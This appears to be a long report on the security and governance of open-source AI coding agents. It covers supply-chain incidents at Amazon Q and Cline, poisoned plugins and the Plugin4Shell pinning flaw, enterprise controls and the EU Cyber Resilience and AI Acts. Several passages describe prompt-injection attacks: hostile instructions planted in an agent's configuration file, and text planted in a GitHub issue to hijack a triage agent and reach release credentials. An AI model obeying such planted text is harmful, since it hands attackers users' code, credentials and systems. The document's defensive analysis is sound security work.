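A coding agent can write a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer still has to understand it. Suppose a project receives 60 pull requests a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, or 20 hours in total. If agents triple the number, reviewing them as carefully takes 60 hours, more than one full-time reviewer can work. The maintainers then have to read less carefully, let the queue grow or turn contributors away. Generated code also tends to look tidy and may pass every test while fixing the wrong thing, so reviewers can't tell from its appearance which pull requests need a closer look.

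Generated issues cause similar work. Projects that hand the sorting or reviewing to an agent expose it to text planted by strangers.

Pillar Security describes an automated agent that attacked popular projects in this way. In a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests, the agent replaced Claude Code's configuration file with hostile instructions, which Claude Code refused to follow. A project can avoid depending on such a refusal by taking the reviewer's instructions from the official code rather than from the pull request. Underhill reports that, after the Novee attacks, OpenAI documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

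### Who may contribute code?

Projects can also limit what reaches the reviewers. The table gives the rules in four projects' contribution guides as of early 2026. Projects revise these guides often, so contributors should check the current version.

| Project | Who may submit code | Discussion beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Only people the Codex team has invited | Outsiders discuss the problem in an issue, and the team may then invite a pull request |
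| Gemini CLI | Anyone who signs Google's contributor agreement | Pull requests should link to an existing issue, and new features need feedback first |
| OpenCode | Anyone | Pull requests must refer to an existing issue, and core features need a design review |
| Goose | Anyone who certifies their right to submit the code | Recommended for larger features |

OpenAI's rule saves its reviewers the most time but also gives up the most outside help. Someone who finds a flaw in Codex can report it and suggest a fix, but normally can't submit the fix themselves. If outside contributors make these tools safer, they do so for Codex mainly through their reports.

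Requiring a linked issue is a weaker filter, because an agent can open the issue too. Requiring a maintainer to agree to the proposal before anyone writes code helps more. These rules can leave reviewers more time to look for malicious code, but none of them detects it.

None of the four projects seems to publish the share of pull requests it accepts. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, reported that Gemini CLI had merged 6,000 pull requests from hundreds of contributors by May 2026. That is about 130 a week since the launch. Google didn't say how many pull requests it had rejected, or how many of the merged ones came from its own employees.

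### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant whose extension for the editor VS Code has public source code. In July 2025, someone inserted code into the extension to make it call Amazon's command-line agent with destructive instructions. Nudge Security writes that these instructions threatened users' files and cloud resources.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build configuration contained a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the official repository, and the release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. AWS didn't explain why nobody had noticed the change before publication.

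The code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from working. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* specifies that the code ran when the extension started but couldn't successfully call the agent. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' environments. The attacker's mistake protected those customers, since every safeguard before installation had failed.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Its notice mentions no new approval step for releases.

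AWS also revised its public statement about the incident. On 23 July, it said that someone had "attempted" a modification and that the issue had not affected end-users. In the 25 July update, it acknowledged that the extension had shipped with the malicious code and told users to remove it.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with a command-line version. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) traces an unauthorised release of Cline to an agent that the project set up in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, so an attacker could take control of it by planting text in an issue.

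The sorting agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but its job on the build server shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published nightly releases. The release job used the cached files without checking them, so an attacker who controlled the agent could reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

The project had two chances to prevent the release. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January, but the team didn't act until he published it on 9 February. The team then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although the management page the team checked showed no active tokens.

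On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous release, but an added installation script installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of people affected may be lower, because build servers and other automated systems also download packages.

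Rizwan describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. But users hadn't agreed to install it, and the same token would have let the attacker publish a program that stole their passwords.

Cline made several changes:

- It removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using shared caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.
- It replaced long-lived npm tokens with temporary access for its release job.
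- It attached an attestation to each release, a signed record of the source commit and the build run that produced it.
- It now requires staff to test that an old credential no longer works.

When Rizwan wrote, the team was still setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports.

The attacker never changed Cline's source code, so reading the public repository would not have revealed the bad release. But public code does make a release easier to check, because anyone can compare the package with its source. Cline's team did this file by file for its earlier npm packages to make sure nobody had tampered with them.

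### Reviewing and pinning plugins

Each plugin has its own author and updates, so a careful release process for the agent doesn't protect users from a bad plugin. Several agents may also use the same plugin. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's developer published a shared plugin format in August 2026.

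A marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins, can review a plugin before listing it, but the plugin may change afterwards. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on the public registry skills.sh in which attackers published harmless copies of real skills, waited for people to install them, and then made the copies malicious. One group of these skills had more than 1.7 million downloads, though this doesn't mean there were 1.7 million victims.

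Pinning is meant to prevent the agent from installing changes that a plugin's author makes after review. The marketplace records the identifier of the reviewed commit, and the agent should install only that commit.

Pinning a plugin's version doesn't cover the web pages it tells the agent to read, which their owners can rewrite after the review without changing the plugin. Automated scanners don't reliably fill this gap. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. The Hacker News (2026) recommends checking what a skill links to, pinning its version and reviewing it again when anything changes.

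A pin may also fail to cover the packages a tool depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on an MCP server that the company Corelight had pinned to one version. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 sets of supporting packages because the launcher ignored the project's list of exact versions. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handled encryption. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could fetch new packages in this way.

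Corelight then froze five servers together with all their packages, which stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks. But in one server, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them affected security. Someone therefore has to keep checking frozen servers for known flaws and approve updates.

### The plugin flaw of September 2026

In September 2026, Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled plugins pinned to a specific commit. All four asked Git for the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code while the agent still reported the approved version.

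The attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking over someone else's account. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so if a user already had the plugin, the substitution could happen without any action on their part when the marketplace approved a newer version.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix only requires the agent to check which commit it obtained and stop if that differs from the pinned commit. The marketplace can't do this check for the agent, because Git selects the code on the user's computer.

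Air Security told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked their release pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the public record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a repair in version 2.1.179 | The release notes of 16 June don't mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI repaired it in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check of plugin commits |
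| GitHub Copilot | No repair reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | Google told the researchers it would not repair a deprecated product | No repair planned |

Air Security sells plugin security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But OpenAI's changelog supports Air Security's main finding, because it records the addition of the missing check.

The attack on Copilot relies on names that imitate commit identifiers, and GitHub replied that its site blocks such names. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's block therefore protects many Copilot users, but not those who install plugins hosted elsewhere. It may not protect Gemini CLI users even when the plugin is hosted on GitHub, because the attack on Gemini CLI uses a different kind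 of name.

### Does Google still support Gemini CLI?

Google's reported refusal is hard to reconcile with its promise in May. Lyalin and Mullen wrote that enterprise customers would keep their access and that Google would continue to support Gemini CLI with new models "and other updates". Only the consumer service ended in June, and people with paid API keys could still use the tool.

The word "deprecated" is therefore inaccurate for companies that still pay for Gemini CLI. Google may have meant that only consumers should move to its newer agent, Antigravity. It may also have intended "other updates" to exclude some security fixes. Air Security's account is the only source for the refusal, so Google's exact position is uncertain.

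An installation without plugins isn't exposed to this flaw, and the licence allows a company to add the missing check to its own copy. Help Net Security's conclusion that every existing installation would stay exposed indefinitely therefore goes further than the evidence. But a company that adds the check would have to maintain its own copy, which is a lot to ask of a customer who was promised support. Enterprise users should ask Google for a written answer about this flaw and, until they get one, avoid plugins from repositories they don't control.

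### Which safeguard protects which step?

The Amazon and Cline incidents show why a project needs more than one release safeguard. The table lists what four common ones could have done in each case.

| Safeguard | Step it protects | Amazon Q | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval of code | Merging | Could have stopped the change if the token couldn't bypass the rule | No effect, because the source code stayed the same |
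| Signed releases with a record of origin | Building and publishing | No effect, because the official process built the release | Could have blocked the release if the registry or installer required the record |
| Reproducible builds | Building | No effect, because the source contained the harmful code | Would have exposed the extra script to anyone who compared the packages |
| Delayed updates | Installation | Would have helped if the delay outlasted the discovery | A one-day delay could have avoided the bad version |

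Two-person approval works only if it also applies to automated accounts. If a project requires two people to approve an employee's change but lets a build token commit without review, an attacker will target the token. A project can also require a second person to approve each publication, which would cover releases like Cline's. But the registry would have to enforce that rule, because an attacker with a stolen token can upload a package without using the project's own system.

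A signature proves that the holder of a key approved a file, but it doesn't show that the file is safe. An attestation also records where the file came from, but users benefit only if some program checks it. Even Cline's new attestations could not detect tampering with the official release job through its cache, because the job could then produce a harmful program with a valid attestation. Removing the shared cache was therefore as important as adding attestations.

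A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source and packages gets an identical file. Outsiders can therefore compare files to detect code added by the build server. This is one of the clearest security benefits of public code, provided that someone repeats the build. Repeating the build can't detect harmful code that was already in the source or packages.

Delaying updates gives other people time to discover a bad release, but the updater also has to skip versions that the maintainers have withdrawn. Cline's bad version, 2.3.0, was the latest for only eight hours, and Cline marked it as deprecated. But npm lets people install deprecated versions, so an updater that simply picks the newest version at least a day old could have chosen 2.3.0 the next morning, while the clean version was still too recent.

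The delay also leaves users exposed to flaws that the new version fixes. A sensible compromise is to wait a day or so before installing ordinary updates, but to install announced security fixes immediately.

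## Who decides a project's future, and what can users do if they disagree?

Users can choose when to install a release, but the project's owner decides what goes into it and whether there will be another. The owner may also control the model service that the tool depends on. In June 2026, Google closed the model service to most individual users of Gemini CLI, though the code stayed public.

### What an open-source licence grants

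| Right | Does the licence grant it? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Nobody, for versions already published |
| Copy, change and share it | Yes, if the required notices stay in place | Nobody, for versions already published |
| Contribute to the project | No, though anyone may offer a change | The maintainers |
| Decide what the project does next | No | The owner, or whoever the project's rules put in charge |
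| Publish under the project's name | No | The holders of the trademark and the registry account |
| Use the model service | No | The company that runs the model |

Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Goose use the Apache-2.0 licence. A project's owner can make later versions closed-source or stop releasing them, but can't withdraw a published version from people who follow the licence's terms. Users who object can start a fork, a separate project built from a copy of the published code, but the licence doesn't give them the right to use the original project's trademarks.

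### Gemini CLI's withdrawal from consumers

Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025 with free access for individuals. On 19 May 2026, Google announced it would move individual users to a new tool, Antigravity CLI. By then, Gemini CLI had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 6,000 merged pull requests, according to Lyalin and Mullen.

On 18 June, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI requests from free users and from subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans, after giving them 30 days to switch. Companies with a Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licence kept their access, as did anyone with a paid API key.

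Lyalin and Mullen argued that developers now need several agents working together, and that terminal tools therefore have to share a backend with the rest of their work. Antigravity CLI uses the same harness as Google's desktop application, so improvements reach both. It kept Gemini CLI's skills, hooks, subagents and extensions, but not all of its features.

Antigravity CLI is also closed source. The day after the announcement, Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* that its public repository contained only a change log, a readme and an animated demonstration. One Hacker News commenter mentioned a Google employee's remark that the company might open the code, but Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI* still listed the tool as proprietary in late October.

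Google's reasons for wanting a single product don't explain why that product had to be closed. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI while keeping its models and servers private, and Google could have done the same.

### Were the critics right?

Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by AI, repeats several objections reported by TechTimes. One commenter said Google was making the project closed source. That isn't literally true, because the repository is still public and Google still releases new versions.

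Another accused Google of collecting contributions and then moving the code into a closed product. The licence would allow Google or anyone else to do this. But Gemini CLI is written in TypeScript (Willison, 2026) and Antigravity CLI is written in Go, so Google couldn't have just copied the files. It could have reused designs or the instructions for the model, but outsiders can't check because they can't read the new code.

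Andrea Alberti, who had 27 merged commits in Gemini CLI, asked whether he was "essentially working for free" on software that only enterprises would use. Individuals can still use the tool with a paid key, but his objection is harder to answer because contributors who relied on free access now have to pay to use their own work with Google's models.

FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI's Short Life and Google's Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* questions the need for a unified platform, since Google let enterprise customers keep Gemini CLI. Google may just have wanted to give companies more time. The article is wrong that the change spared all paying users, because it affected AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

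Closed code can also make a tool less safe on systems that its developer doesn't support. In the FreeBSD forum thread *Google antigravity-cli*, a user explains that FreeBSD users can't compile the tool themselves. The suggested workaround is to run the Linux version through emulation with its sandbox turned off. If the source code were available, somebody could at least try to adapt the sandbox to FreeBSD.

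### The repository since June

Lyalin promised that the repository would stay under Apache-2.0 "with no changes", and that Google would keep adding new models, bug fixes and security fixes for enterprise customers.

Google has continued to fix security flaws. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists eleven versions, 0.54 to 0.64, between early August and mid-October. Version 0.59.0 treats a folder as untrusted if the trust check fails, and version 0.61.0 adds protection against prompt injection through build files. These fixes are hard to reconcile with Google's reported refusal to repair the September plugin flaw because the product was deprecated.

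The promise about new models looks weaker. Google's *Latest stable release* (2026) carries a notice that Gemini CLI "has not been optimized for Gemini 4 Argon" and directs people who want that model to Antigravity. The notice makes no exception for enterprise customers.

On 22 November, the same page still listed version 0.64.0, from 13 October, as the latest stable release. That is a gap of almost six weeks in a project that had released a version about once a week. Google may have slowed development, or the page may have been out of date.

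The group writing the code also looks small. Eight accounts wrote all the changes in version 0.64.0 that didn't come from Google's release bot. One release is a small sample, and the release notes don't show who employs these contributors. But a project that depends on so few people could slow down quickly if Google reassigned them.

### What a fork keeps, and what it needs

Developers who fork Gemini CLI would keep all the code, including the permission rules and sandboxes, and could change any of it. They would not get Google's trademarks, npm package or model service.

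A fork would first need maintainers, and even established projects struggle to find enough. *goose maintains goose* (Scarlett and Longwell, 2025) reports that Goose often receives pull requests and issues faster than its maintainers can process them, so the team uses Goose itself to help sort and review them. Google seems to use agents on Gemini CLI in a similar way, since version 0.57.0 includes 13 fixes labelled "SSR Agent". A small fork could copy this approach, but somebody would still have to check the results.

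A fork would also need a model provider. The simplest option is for each user to supply a paid Gemini key, but Google's own version also accepts those keys, so a fork would offer these users little. To replace the lost free access, the fork's developers would have to connect it to another company's models or to models that run on the user's computer.

Keeping a fork secure takes continuing work. While Google keeps publishing fixes, the fork's maintainers can copy them, but they have to notice each one, adapt it to their code, test it and release it. This gets harder as the two versions grow apart. Until the fork releases a fix, attackers can learn about the flaw from Google's public one. Scanners that look for Google's package name may not recognise the fork, so its maintainers would have to publish their own advisories. If Google stopped fixing flaws, the maintainers would also have to find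 and repair them on their own.

Finally, a fork needs its own release channel, with a new package name and well-protected publishing credentials. A copy made with GitHub's fork button has none of this. Its readme still has the instructions for installing Google's package, so someone who follows them gets Google's version.

A project's fork count is a poor measure of how many alternatives its users have. Agentic AI Foundation's *goose* listed 4,762 GitHub forks of Goose in July 2026, but developers commonly create a fork just to prepare a pull request.

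Alibaba's Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, is the clearest example of a fork with the necessary resources, since Alibaba has its own developers and models. No one seems to have published a comparison of how quickly it adopts Google's security fixes. Users of any fork can check its release notes for specific fixes, such as the April one for automatic trust in headless mode. If the fork copied the code before that fix and its notes don't mention the flaw, users should ask the maintainers whether it is still there.

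For most individuals, a paid key or a different agent is more practical than a fork. A fork makes more sense for a company that already has developers to maintain it and needs something the original won't provide.

### Company control and foundation control

OpenAI controls Codex CLI, and Anomaly controls OpenCode. Either company can change its tool's direction without a vote by users or contributors. A company with this control can make decisions quickly and pay people to carry them out, but it can also put its own business first, as critics accuse Google of doing.

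Block, the payments company that created Goose, gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. The foundation's other founding contributors were Anthropic and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), although both sell agents that compete with Goose. In April 2026, the code moved from Block's GitHub account to one for the foundation's project (Neale, 2026, *goose repo and site migrating to aaif*).

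The table summarises who makes the main decisions under Goose's governance file. Core Maintainers are the three to seven people who set the project's direction.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Routine changes | Contributors and maintainers by consensus; Core Maintainers can merge a clearly beneficial change quickly |
| Major changes | A majority of Core Maintainers, after at least a week of public review |
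| Appointing or removing maintainers, including Core Maintainers | A majority of Core Maintainers |
| Deadlocks | Goose's creator, Bradley Axen |
| Changes to these rules | A majority of Core Maintainers, with approval from the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project |

Ordinary contributors have no vote, and only the existing Core Maintainers can promote them to a role that has one. A maintainer who objects to being removed has to appeal to the same group that made the decision. Membership depends on individual contributions rather than employer, but the rules don't limit how many Core Maintainers may work for one company. Block's employees could therefore hold a majority even though Block no longer owns the project.

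Moving to the foundation had a limited effect on daily decisions because Core Maintainers already had the final say under Block. But Block can no longer change the governance rules by itself, and the Linux Foundation entity sets trademark policy. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, although the licence lets anyone use it in a closed-source product.

Companies fund the Agentic AI Foundation through membership fees. Platinum members pay at least $350,000, and each gets a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. All eight Platinum places are taken. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and elect a shared representative. Silver fees start at $5,000 for small companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free but can't vote.

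Each Platinum member also has one representative on the foundation's Technical Committee, which sets entry requirements and reviews proposals for new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the board. Platinum members have a lot of influence over the foundation's priorities, but Goose's rules give decisions about its code to the Core Maintainers.

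A fork of Gemini CLI could apply to join the foundation too. In September, the foundation introduced an entry level called Sandbox for early projects, but these projects receive no funding, marketing or scanning, according to *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026). To reach the next level, a project needs two unrelated organisations using it in production and six months of commits from at least two organisations. The foundation would give a fork a neutral home, but the fork's developers would still have to find maintainers and pay for security work themselves.

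Foundation control wouldn't have stopped Google from withdrawing its model service either. Goose's users are better protected against such a decision because the tool works with models from several companies and with models that run on their own computers. If one provider withdraws, they can switch to another model and keep using Goose.

### Do contributors have a say over safety defaults?

Contributors can propose a safer default and argue for it, but in none of these projects do they have a formal vote on it.

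In January 2026, Gemini CLI version 0.24.0 changed the default folder trust to untrusted "for increased safety," according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026). The notes credit the change to a named GitHub account. Anyone can propose such a change in a pull request, but Google decides whether to merge it.

The change probably protected fewer people than the release note suggests, because the trust feature was still off by default in August and didn't cover headless runs until April. The change may have affected only interactive users who had turned the feature on. A contributor who wanted to protect everyone else would have needed Google to turn the feature on for them.

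Anomaly likewise chose OpenCode 2's more permissive defaults. Users who disagree can change their own settings, but the licence gives them no way to change the official version for everyone.

Goose's rules could give contributors more chance to object. If a new default counts as a major change, the maintainers have to allow a week of public comment before the Core Maintainers vote. But it isn't clear from the rules whether changing an approval setting is major. If the Core Maintainers treat such a change as routine, they can merge it much faster.

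Public pressure may not change a decision either. The most common reaction to Google's May announcement on GitHub was a thumbs-down, and Google still withdrew the consumer service on the planned date. Users who depend on a safeguard should therefore set it explicitly in their own configuration and check it after each major upgrade.

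## What do employers, standards bodies and the law require?

An employer can set safeguards for all its developers at once and prevent them from turning those safeguards off. But in each of the main tools, some company settings stop applying if a developer changes an option or signs out.

### What an employer can enforce

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of company settings for Codex. Users can't override "requirements", but they can change "managed defaults" during a session, and Codex restores those defaults the next time it starts. An employer who wants to ban full access therefore has to make the ban a requirement. Employers can also use requirements to forbid sessions without approvals, make the automated reviewer mandatory, have Codex ignore users' own hooks, and allow only MCP servers whose name and either command or web address match an approved list.

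An employer can also forbid Codex from reading certain files, such as SSH keys. On Windows, this rule restricts Codex's file tools but not shell commands, so a command could still print the keys.

Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers when a developer signs in with a company plan. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without the requirements. Employers can avoid this by installing them on each computer. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives similar advice for Claude Code because the operating system can protect a local file from changes.

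Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* for Gemini CLI describes controls that users can't override on their own machines. As of May 2026, these blocked YOLO mode by default and kept extensions, MCP servers and skills off until an administrator allowed them. An administrator can also add MCP servers to every developer's setup, but calls to these servers run without approval unless the administrator changes that default.

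The other method is a system settings file, which is easier to bypass. Gemini CLI's enterprise guide warns that a user could set an environment variable to make the program read a different file. Google suggests a wrapper script that resets the variable each time the program starts, which makes this harder but not impossible. The file also needs an explicit list of approved MCP servers, since users can otherwise add their own.

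OpenCode separates settings from policies. Company settings override a user's own, but OpenCode's *Config* explains that they can't stop users from adding model providers, MCP servers or plugins. Policies can prevent these additions. Because a policy can only allow or deny, an employer can use one to block a command but not to require a prompt before it runs.

OpenCode's *Policies* also describes several ways for a policy to fail. OpenCode drops a rule that contains a mistake, records a warning and applies the remaining rules. Versions before 2.2.3 ignore the current rules for MCP servers, skills and plugins. Policies that a company sends through OpenCode Console stay in force during an outage but disappear when the developer disconnects the account. A company can close this last gap with a locally installed policy that permits only its own Console workspace.

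| Control | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block approval-free use | Requirement; users can't override it | Admin control; on by default | Policies can block actions but can't force a prompt |
| Approve MCP servers | Requirement, matched by name and identity | Admin control; the approved list was in preview in May | Policy, matched by name only |
| Restrict extensions | Requirement can ignore users' hooks | Admin control; extensions and skills off by default | Policy can block named plugins and skills |
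| Send logs to a central server | Managed default; users can change it during a session | System settings file | A separate Microsoft add-on keeps a local log |
| Main way around the controls | Cloud requirements don't load if the download fails without a saved copy | An environment variable redirects the system settings file | Disconnecting removes Console policies |

Logging is the weakest control in all three. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* reports that OpenAI's compliance service doesn't cover Codex on a user's own computer, and suggests that employers enforce logging through a required hook. Microsoft's *OpenCode governance* describes the company's add-on, which by default writes its log to the user's configuration folder, where the user, and probably the agent, can edit it.

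Developers can also avoid the harness's controls by installing another agent or, if the agent is open source, by building their own copy without the checks. Managed settings therefore protect mainly against carelessness. To restrain someone determined to get around them, an employer needs limits that don't depend on the harness, such as narrow credentials, a company firewall and protected branches in the shared repository.

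### When free software falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected hardware. It covers products that someone supplies in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if users pay nothing. The Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, list several signs of commercial supply:

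- charging for the software, or charging more than cost for technical support;
- using the software as a platform to earn money from other services;
- requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability;
- accepting donations that exceed the project's costs, unless there is no intention to make a profit.

A project doesn't become commercial by making regular releases or by accepting money or code from companies. People who contribute to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act.

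A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess their products' security risks, check the components they use, and fix flaws for at least five years, or for as long as the product is expected to be used if that is shorter. They may be able to fix only the latest version if users can move to it at no cost, which would suit agents that are updated weekly.

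Annex I of the Act also requires manufacturers to publish information about a flaw once they have released a fix, unless they have a good reason to delay. If that duty were already in force and Anomaly counted as a manufacturer, OpenCode's unannounced fix in September would be hard to reconcile with it. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

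### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. They also cover products already on the market, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) points out. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must report it to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

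1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy, it sends a final report.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. If it takes too long, the response team may do so instead.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Anomaly therefore had to report the sign-in flaw it fixed on 28 September only if it knew of real attacks.

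Manufacturers must report severe incidents on a similar schedule, with the final report due a month after the 72-hour notice. This duty is broader because it includes incidents that could lead to malicious code in the product or on users' systems. The theft of Cline's publishing token would probably qualify if it happened now, provided Cline's developer counts as a manufacturer. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

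### Three cases

OpenAI gives Codex CLI away, but most people use it with a ChatGPT account or a paid API key. That closely resembles the recital's example of free software that helps its maker sell other services, so OpenAI is very likely a manufacturer. The product may also include OpenAI's model service, because the Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer develops and the product needs for one of its functions. Codex also works with other companies' models, which is an argument against including OpenAI's service. OpenCode users often choose another company's model, which would normally fall outside Anomaly's product.

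A foundation that hosts an agent such as Goose has lighter duties. Non-profit development isn't commercial if the organisation spends all its surplus on non-profit goals. The foundation may instead be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. A steward must document a security policy, help developers handle flaws, and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws, to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development. Stewards don't face fines for breaking the Act.

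An unpaid individual who publishes an agent, sells nothing and collects no data is outside these duties. An individual can't be a steward either, because the Act limits that role to organisations with legal personality. This changes if the maintainer starts selling a hosted version or charges more for support than it costs to provide. The effect of donations is less clear, because the Act doesn't specify whether a maintainer's own unpaid time counts as a cost.

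An individual maintainer may benefit from the Act, because a company that builds the agent into a commercial product and finds a flaw in the agent must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. A company that markets its own modified copy of the agent, as Alibaba does with Qwen Code, takes on a manufacturer's duties for that copy if it supplies it commercially in the EU.

### What remains uncertain about the Act

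Guidance published by the European Commission on 27 July 2026 confirms that freely available open-source software is generally outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity (Open Source For You, *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*). The guidance "changes no obligation and no date" (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means (Thomas Murray, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

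The steward role is the least settled part. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) counts companies that support a project without directly selling it as stewards, and acknowledges many open questions about their responsibilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. For Goose, the steward could be the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project, or both. Block, which no longer owns Goose, might also qualify if it still provides sustained support.

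It is also unclear when stewards must start reporting. The reporting article has applied since September 2026, but the article that extends it to stewards doesn't apply until December 2027. A cautious foundation would report exploited flaws now, which the Act allows anyone to do voluntarily.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, a separate EU law, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, give information to developers who build on them, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether people use the model through an open-source harness or a closed one.

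The AI Act has no rules specifically for a harness, such as which commands need approval, how a sandbox should work or whether a project may supply its own settings. A harness joined to a model probably counts as an "AI system", but the Act's detailed rules on human oversight and automatic logs apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ordinary coding isn't on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

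Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its manufacturer documents this. For an ordinary coding agent, a flaw in the permission rules therefore falls mainly under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Voluntary advice from NIST and OWASP

NIST, the US standards agency, expanded its work on agents in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, limit what they may do and trace their actions to a responsible person. These documents gather views and set out plans, but none is a standard that developers can comply with.

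OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, released more specific guidance in December 2025. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, compromised plugins and poisoned memory. It also warns that people may trust an agent too readily, which makes approval prompts less effective. The guidance is voluntary, although a customer's contract can require a supplier to follow it.

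| Source | Binding? | Approval | Identity and access | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers from December 2027 | No rule on approving an agent's actions | Protect against unauthorised access, for example through authentication | Record relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for users |
| AI Act | Yes, but these rules cover only high-risk systems | A person must be able to oversee and stop the system | No rule on an agent's credentials | The system must record events automatically |
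| OWASP guidance | No | Ask a person before high-impact or destructive actions | Short-lived permissions for a particular task | Keep tamper-resistant records of tool calls |
| NIST's early 2026 documents | No | Under study | Under study | Under study |

No binding rule in the table requires an ordinary coding agent to ask before it deletes a folder. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to have secure default settings, and an authority could argue that an agent with unrestricted shell access does not meet this requirement. OpenCode's developers could reply that users want the tool to have such access. Each manufacturer must write a risk assessment, and should at least have to explain its choice there.

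### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Suppose a company's developer installs a plugin, and the agent then uploads customer records to a stranger. Each party involved controlled a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it controls | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its service | Its duties under the AI Act and its contracts with customers |
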